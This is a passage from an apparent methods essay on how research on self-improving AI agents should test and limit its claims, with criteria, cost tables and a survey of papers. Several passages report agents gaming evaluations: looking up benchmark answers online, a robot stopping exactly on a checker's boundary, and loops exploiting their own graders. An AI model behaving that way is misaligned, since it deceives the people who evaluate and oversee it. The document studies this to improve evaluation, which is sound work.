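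An explanation can also be wrong about the original environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent includes changes besides its better file editor, and it gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, whose single-file exercises should depend less on an editor. The editor may help more than it seems to, or the other changes may have produced most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues could find out by removing one change at a time and rerunning the agent.

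Logs can help with this. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares scaffolds on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The Codex CLI scaffold used direct fixes 82% of the time, compared with 49% for CORE-Agent, and this tendency correlated closely with overall accuracy.

If a mechanism has been checked in this way, it can extend a claim to particular environments with the same problem and support factors. For the file editor, these would be other tasks with long files, including those in other programming languages. The memory might help in new domains, but only where tasks recur and the feedback is good. Neither mechanism supports a claim about environments that nobody has examined.

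### What one environment can settle

One environment is enough by itself to support an existence claim, which states that a method works in at least one place. The Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments show that a system can rewrite its own scaffold and solve many more programming tasks while its model stays frozen. This claim isn't about a population of environments, so it doesn't require testing a sample of them. The gain only has to be real in the environment where it occurred, and repeated runs and fresh tasks can confirm that.

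Showing that something is possible can be important when people doubt it. One successful transfer to mathematics grading was enough to show that an improver can be useful in a domain where it never practised.

One environment can also refute a universal claim, if the result there is too large or too consistent to be noise. Dynamic Cheatsheet's large loss on WebShop refutes the claim that it never makes an agent worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results outside coding similarly refute the claim that running it in any domain will reliably produce a better agent. The median of five runs was zero in both paper review and robotics, so at least three runs in each ended with a score of about zero.

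One success can't show that a method always helps, and one failure can't show that it never does. Most claims that an agent has become "better in general" fall between these extremes, meaning that it improved on average or in most environments. A single gain is weak evidence for such claims, as the earlier calculation for unbroken success showed.

A test chosen because a claim seems likely to fail on it can provide stronger evidence than one chosen at random. If the file editor's developers claim that it helps with all programming, they should most expect it to fail on short single-file exercises. A clear gain on those exercises would support their claim more than another gain on large projects, but it would still be evidence only about programming.

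### Whether broader testing costs too much

The practical argument for testing in only one or two environments is that most research groups can't afford more. One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000, and few universities could pay for ten. If reviewers insisted on ten environments, perhaps only large companies could publish in the field.

This is a good reason to let small groups publish results from one or two environments. But it doesn't show that the gains carry over to other environments, so it doesn't justify a broader claim.

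A test of transfer also costs less than the argument implies, because most of the money goes into the search. The search scores dozens of candidates, whereas the test runs only the starting agent and the final one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of $350 for 60 tasks works out to about $5.80 per attempt. The table compares three ways of testing both agents, assuming, as before, that task noise has a standard deviation of 50 points and that true gains vary between environments by 10 points.

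| Test of both agents | Attempts | Cost | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 environment, 500 tasks | 1,000 | $5,800 | 10.2 points |
| 5 environments, 20 tasks each | 200 | $1,200 | 6.7 points |
| 10 environments, 50 tasks each | 1,000 | $5,800 | 3.9 points |

On these assumptions, the test in five environments is more informative than the test on 500 tasks in a single environment, and costs a fifth as much. The test in ten environments would add about a quarter to the cost of the original search.

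Hardy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from real data on nine agent benchmarks. They studied how reliably a test would rank models across diverse tasks. They project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Choosing the mix of tests carefully could cut the projected cost by up to 83%. These figures are about ranking models, not measuring an agent's gain, but the saving arises for the same reason as in the table.

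Their projections leave out the cost of setting up each new benchmark, which can be the largest expense for a small group. Someone has to install the environment, connect the agent to it and check that the scoring works. Shared software can reduce this work. Rodionov's framework, EnvTraverse, gives every environment the same interface for receiving actions and returning observations, so an agent can run in a new environment without changes to its code. Someone still has to connect each environment to the framework, but other groups can then reuse that connection.

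## Limiting a claim to environments that are tracked reproducibly

A test in ten environments is better than a test in two only if the ten results are sound. If a shopping website changed its layout after the starting agent's test and before the final agent's, the new layout could explain the gain. Counting such a result makes a claim look broader without supporting it better. One remedy is to count an environment towards a claim only if the researchers recorded enough about it for others to repeat the measurement.

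### Seven criteria

The table sets out an unofficial working standard. Most of it comes from the reporting recommendations of Chen and colleagues, who build on two earlier surveys. The reasons for fixing versions and releasing logs come mainly from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), for which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and examined many of the logs.

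| Criterion | What the researchers record |
|---|---|
| Fixed version and task split | the exact tasks, tools, model and settings, and which tasks guided the changes |
| Held-out tasks | scores on tasks that played no part in choosing any change, checkpoint or setting |
| Independent grader | who or what scored the final test, and whether it could share the errors of the loop's own grader |
| Repeated runs | results from two or more complete runs of the loop, with their spread |
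| Scores by round | held-out scores at rounds chosen in advance, next to the loop's own scores |
| Equal budget | what the starting agent achieves with the same money or computation |
| Released logs | what each agent did on each task, and what it cost |

### Versions and conditions

A score can depend heavily on conditions that a short report leaves out. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the visual games of ARC-AGI-3. According to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare models.

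Both scores are legitimate if the reader knows which harness produced them. But they come from the same model and differ by 37 points, which is more than the Darwin Gödel Machine gained on SWE-bench. A developer who tested the starting agent under one harness and the final agent under the other could report a large gain even if the agent had not changed.

A self-improving agent often changes its own scaffold, so researchers can't hold the scaffold fixed. They can instead list the parts that the self-improvement loop was allowed to change and keep everything else constant, including time limits, the number of attempts and the software that runs the test.

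The model may also change without the team knowing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind an online service without notice. They add that services such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, could by default supply differently compressed versions of a model under one name. An agent tested in March and again in June may therefore have run on different models. Alternating tests of the starting and final agents within the same week largely removes this problem.

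A benchmark that stays fixed can also be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark has this fault. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks.

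Faulty tests can hide a gain by rejecting correct repairs. They can also produce a false gain if the loop teaches the agent to match details that the tests check but that are missing from the bug report. If researchers have recorded the version and the result for each task, they can later drop the faulty tasks and recalculate the gain without rerunning the agents.

### Tasks and graders outside the loop

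A self-improving agent needs to be tested on held-out tasks because of how its loop selects changes. Chen and colleagues collected several cases where held-out results differed greatly from the loop's own measure of improvement. In a system called R²Flow, the loop accepted changes using labels derived from its own reward. Most of those changes raised the reward but lowered the score on held-out tasks.

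The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding system, went from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided its changes. The resulting scaffold then gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other sets of software repairs, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. These are useful gains, and they are good evidence of transfer within coding. But anyone who saw only the 42-point gain on the original tasks would expect three or four times as much. (The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so selection need not explain the whole gap.)

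Held-out tasks can stop being held out even after the search is over. Suppose a team tries ten saved versions of its agent on the test tasks and reports the best one. The team has used the test tasks to choose the agent, so the reported score is too high for the same reason that a score from inside the loop is.

A result can depend on the grader even when the tasks are new. The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves agents together with the graders that judge them. Its agent for writing mathematical proofs beat a human-built agent when the scoring panel included one of the system's own graders. Without that grader, the advantage disappeared, with the evolved agent scoring 4.03 and the human-built agent 4.08. The developers published both results, so readers can see how much the advantage depended on the grader.

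When a team can't remove the loop's grader from the final test, Chen and colleagues recommend checking the grader's scores against a reference, such as expert labels, on work the agent produced after the improvement. Agreement on the starting agent's work is not enough, because the loop may since have found the grader's weaknesses.

### Runs, rounds and budgets

A single run of a self-improvement loop produces one agent, which may have turned out well by luck. In its developers' tests, the best single-run result from MedForge-RSI, a system for detecting faked medical images, often failed to repeat with other random seeds. Scoring the same final agent five times would not reveal this, because all five scores would measure the result of the same run.

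The earlier calculation for unbroken success works better for runs than for environments, because new runs of the same loop are independent random draws. If two runs both produce a gain, the chance that another run produces no gain could still be as high as 78%. But a large gain with little spread is more convincing than the count alone, and two runs are much better than one because they give some idea of the spread.

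Scores by round show whether improvement continued and whether the loop's own score reflected it. ECG-RSI, a system that learns to interpret electrocardiograms, cut its error rate on the feedback tasks from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when scores fell on three of the seven. The total gain alone would not show that progress had almost stopped.

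More rounds can also undo earlier gains. DataFoundry, which prepares training data, did best after two rounds, and a third lowered its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3. If developers choose in advance which rounds to test, they can't present the best score as the result of steady improvement.

The comparison with equal budgets tests whether a gain comes from extra spending rather than a better method. A loop spends money on dozens of candidates, and the starting agent might also do better with the same budget, for example by making many attempts and choosing the best. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI research agents improve other agents under a fixed budget. When they doubled the budget from $500 to $1,000, results improved in three of the four cases they tested. If one method had received $500 and another $1,000, readers could easily have mistaken the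 effect of the larger budget for a better method.

One proposal can use far more money, tokens or computing time than another, so equal numbers of proposals do not mean equal budgets. Researchers should state which of these quantities they matched.

### Released logs

A score doesn't show how the agent achieved it. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to inspect the logs from four benchmarks and found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, and looking up the answers. They also found a data leak in a scaffold that other researchers had built for customer service tasks, and had to discard its results after paying for the runs.

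An improvement loop makes such shortcuts more dangerous because it tends to keep whatever raises the score. A change that teaches an agent to find the answers online could look like the best improvement of the run. Other researchers can discover the shortcut only if the logs are public or an auditor can read them.

Records are more trustworthy if the agent doesn't keep them itself. In RSIGym, the services that train and test candidates store the submitted data, the test logs and an itemised list of costs, regardless of what the agent reports. When the search ends, the platform scores the selected system once, with settings fixed in advance. Meng and colleagues claim gains only in the systems that the agents worked on, and leave open whether those systems would make later rounds of research more productive.

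### How many papers meet the criteria

Very few papers meet the whole standard. Chen and colleagues searched the online research archive arXiv for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 and kept 114. Each describes a working loop that retains changes, tests the result and claims some improvement. Papers were not excluded if their loops had failed. Of the 114 papers, 90 use "recursive self-improvement" to describe their own loop or system, and the other 24 use the phrase only as motivation.

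An AI assistant read every paper and proposed answers to 30 questions, such as whether the test tasks were also used to help choose a checkpoint. To check these answers, a person answered the same questions for 30 randomly chosen papers without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 answers. A third reader, who didn't know which answer was whose, settled each disagreement from the paper's text and sided with the person in 174 cases.

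One of the 30 papers later turned out not to qualify. Of the other 29, 22 belong to the main group of 90, and the figures for that group include their corrected answers.

| | All 90 papers | The 22 with human-checked codes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 45% |
| Two or more complete runs, tested beyond the development tasks | 22% | 14% |
| Scope gap | 30% | 55% |

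The field looks worse on all three measures when people check the papers. They found a scope gap in 12 of the 22 papers whose scope they checked, or 55%, with a 95% interval for the true share of about 35% to 73%. Among the 68 papers whose scope no person checked, the survey records a gap in only 15, or 22%, so the assistant probably missed many. If the human-checked share held for all 90 papers, about 49 would have a scope gap instead of the 27 recorded.

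Papers often miss other criteria too. Of the 90 papers, 43% report held-out scores by round and 37% compare their loop with a baseline at an equal budget. Nearly three-quarters report only one run or don't state the number of runs. Six papers combine held-out scores by round, repeated runs and an equal-budget comparison, so even if all six met the remaining criteria, at most 7% of the papers would meet the full standard.

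The search phrase might have selected an unusually weak group of papers, but 20 established works, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, have similar gaps. A quarter of them report repeated runs, and a fifth report an equal-budget comparison. Papers posted since the start of September 2026 use properly held-out tasks more often than earlier ones, 66% compared with 46%. This may be a sign of progress, but a difference of that size could be chance.

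A paper can have a scope gap without making a false claim, because Chen and colleagues compare what it presents in its title, abstract and introduction, including statements of motivation, with what it tests. MetaRSI, for example, argues in its abstract that recursive self-improvement must eventually work in sciences where people settle questions by argument, replication or measurement, but its experiments cover coding and scientific problems with exact answers. This is a scope gap under Chen and colleagues' rule, even though the developers were describing an ambition.

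HELIX has "co-evolution" of model and harness in its title but states only in its limitations section that the developers did not train an updated model. Under the rule, this still counts as a gap despite the admission, because many people read only the title and abstract.

### Rewriting an abstract

Suppose developers let a hypothetical agent, Weaver, rewrite its own scaffold while it practised repairing 12 Python projects, and then tested it in five environments.

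| Environment | Gain in points | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to eight other Python projects | +15 | none |
| Programming exercises in Rust | +7 | none |
| A live shopping website | +9 | fixed version, because the site changed between the two tests |
| Research reports | +16 | independent grader, because the same model had scored changes in the loop |
| Data analysis | +12 | held-out tasks, because the developers reported the best of six checkpoints |

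Their first abstract reads:

> Weaver is a self-improving agent that gets better across domains. It gains an average of 11.8 points on five benchmarks covering coding, web use, research and data analysis.

The average is correct. But the two sound results both come from programming, so "across domains" rests entirely on the three flawed ones. The largest gain is also the one that a biased grader could most easily have produced. A version that keeps to the evidence might read:

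Weaver rewrites its own scaffold while its model stays fixed. After practising on 12 Python projects, it solved 46% of repairs in eight other projects, compared with 31% for the starting agent. On Rust exercises it scored 47%, compared with 40%. Both results are averages over five complete runs. With the same total budget, the starting agent reached 38% on the repairs and 44% on the Rust exercises. We do not know whether the gains extend beyond programming. Scores also rose in exploratory tests on shopping, research reports and data analysis, but each test had a flaw that could explain the rise.

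The new abstract is longer and less exciting, but more useful to someone choosing an agent. It shows that Weaver's advantage over spending more on the starting agent is 8 points for Python repairs but only 3 for Rust, a difference readers couldn't see from the original average.

Counting two environments instead of five also limits how far anyone should generalise. Even if the environments were a random sample, gains in both would be much weaker evidence of general improvement than gains in all five.

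The developers could make some of the other results usable with fairly little work. If they kept the research reports, experts could grade them again without new runs. For data analysis, they could choose one checkpoint by a fixed rule and test it on new tasks. The website would take more work, since they would have to save a copy of it and run both agents on that copy.

Developers should set the criteria before they see the scores. Otherwise, they could use the rule to exclude bad results. If Weaver had lost 12 points on data analysis, its developers might have used the problem with the checkpoints as a reason to leave the environment out. Any result from an environment that fails the criteria belongs in the exploratory results, whether it is a gain or a loss.

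### Two papers that state their limits

Some researchers already limit their claims this way. In *AgentEvolver*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that revises eight kinds of component, such as tools, skills and workflows, while it works on a task. They report that it solved 82.08% of the tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 79.07% when it could not revise itself. The abstract names the benchmark and states that the score is the team's own. It also mentions an unsuccessful strategy and describes transfer to independent tasks and total development cost as open questions. A reader of the abstract alone would not mistake the result for a claim about agents in general, although a three-point gain on one benchmark is still not strong evidence.

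EvoPathBench is a more mixed case. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces this benchmark to track an agent's abilities while it rewrites its memories or skills. All of its tasks involve trading, using data from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and simulated markets that behave similarly. The agent learns from five episodes in a row. Before the first episode and after each one, the researchers freeze a copy of what it has learned and test the copy on held-out episodes. This gives six measurements per sequence, a round-by-round record that most papers lack.

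There are 1,800 of these sequences. In a third of them, the agent keeps practising one kind of market. In another third, it practises one kind and then three unrelated kinds, which tests whether it forgets. In the rest, the rule it has learned reverses, such as when a pattern that predicted rising prices begins to predict falling ones. The test episodes come in two versions. One resembles the practice episodes, and the other changes how the agent sees the market or which opponents it trades against.

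Even within trading, gains often failed to carry over to new conditions. The SkillOpt method gained 0.763 on the benchmark's own scale in familiar conditions but lost 0.273 when conditions changed. SkillBoost, the best method overall, gained 1.597 in familiar conditions and 0.537 in changed ones. None of the nine methods reliably replaced an outdated rule, since no effect remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

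The abstract tells readers that the results come from trading data. But the highlighted conclusions in the main text are about "self-evolution methods" in general, and only the appendix says that tests outside trading are a critical next step. Under the survey's rule, acknowledging the limitation that late would not close a scope gap. The conclusions would match the tests if they read, "In trading tasks, none of the nine methods we tested reliably revised an outdated rule."

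### Work that is hard to score

One objection is that this standard favours coding, mathematics and other work that a program can check. Repeatable, independent graders are much harder to find for teaching, legal advice or new scientific theories. If only well-tracked environments count, researchers may avoid the work that people care about most.

The survey partly supports this objection. Of 65 papers on work with checkable answers, 57 used a program, simulator or answer key to score the final test. Only 25 papers included more open-ended work. Of those, five had no test beyond the development tasks, four used only a model judge, one used only human raters, and the other 15 mixed several kinds of grader.

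The standard also allows grading by experts or by a model. Experts can compare work from the starting and final agents without knowing which is which. If they preferred the final agent's work in 65 of 100 pairs, a 95% interval for its true rate of preference would be about 55% to 74%. That result would be enough to show an improvement, and a small team could afford this comparison for the final test even if the loop used a cheaper grader. MedRSI, a medical system, similarly used a model judge, which was frozen after being checked against answers that people had settled in advance.

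Open-ended work doesn't seem to make the other criteria much harder to meet. In both groups, 60% of papers test on properly held-out tasks.

Scores computed by a program can also mislead. In one robotics study, the loop accepted only changes that passed replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task, yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The program that checked whether the robot had reached an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary. The score was precise and repeatable, but it did not show that the robot had reached the object.

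The objection still holds for work whose quality takes years to become clear, or on which experts can't agree. For such work, researchers may have to describe what the agent did without claiming that it improved. This is a drawback, but they couldn't use a weaker standard to determine whether the work was better.

### Weak evidence and exploratory results

A more difficult objection is that flawed tests still provide some evidence, and a rule that ignores them discards it. Suppose a flawed test shows a gain 90% of the time if the agent has really improved and 60% of the time if it hasn't. For someone who started out undecided, one such gain raises the probability of a real improvement from 50% to 60%. Gains on three such tests with unrelated flaws raise it to 77%.

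That calculation depends on the tests' flaws being unrelated. If the same biased grader scored all three tests, the second and third gains may add almost no evidence. By comparison, a single sound test that shows a gain 90% of the time after a real improvement and 10% of the time otherwise would raise the probability of a real improvement from 50% to 90%.

Strict rules reject some real improvements. When Lin and colleagues added safeguards to an improvement loop's rule for accepting changes, harmful acceptances fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The safeguards mostly made the loop accept fewer changes and did not make it better at predicting which changes would help on unseen tasks. A strict standard for claims will likewise exclude some that are true.

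Researchers should still publish the result but restrict the claim. Flawed tests can show them where to look next, and people who have to act quickly should use such tests. A company with weak evidence that its agent has become better at breaking into computers shouldn't wait for five complete runs before limiting access to the agent. But the same evidence doesn't justify presenting the improvement as established in a paper's abstract.

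The claim determines how many of the criteria a result must meet. Any claim of improvement needs a fixed version, held-out tasks and an independent grader, plus logs that let others check all three. Researchers who can't afford repeated runs, scores by round or an equal-budget comparison can make a narrower claim instead, as Chen and colleagues suggest for a loop that is too expensive to repeat.

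| Evidence | What the researchers may claim | What remains exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| One run, with a gain on held-out tasks | this agent is better in this environment | whether another run would succeed |
| Several complete runs | the method's average gain in this environment, with its spread | its gain in other environments |
| Held-out scores that rise over scheduled rounds | gains built up over those rounds | whether they would continue |
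| A higher score than the starting agent with an equal budget | the changes did more than extra spending would have done | which of the changes helped |
| Gains in several environments chosen by hand | gains in those environments, by name | gains in the rest of the domain |
| Gains in environments drawn at random from a stated population | an average gain, or a share with gains, in that population | gains outside it |
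| Reused tasks, the loop's own grader or a changed version | no improvement | the score itself, with its flaw |

Exploratory results should stay out of headline averages, and each should appear next to the criterion it fails. They can go in the abstract if the wording makes clear that they are exploratory, as in the second version of Weaver's abstract.

For the Darwin Gödel Machine, this distinction means that the SWE-bench agent's smaller gain on Polyglot deserves more attention than its headline gain. The headline gain is an exploratory measure of how much better the agent is at repairing software, while the Polyglot gain supports the claim that this particular agent became better at a second kind of programming task.
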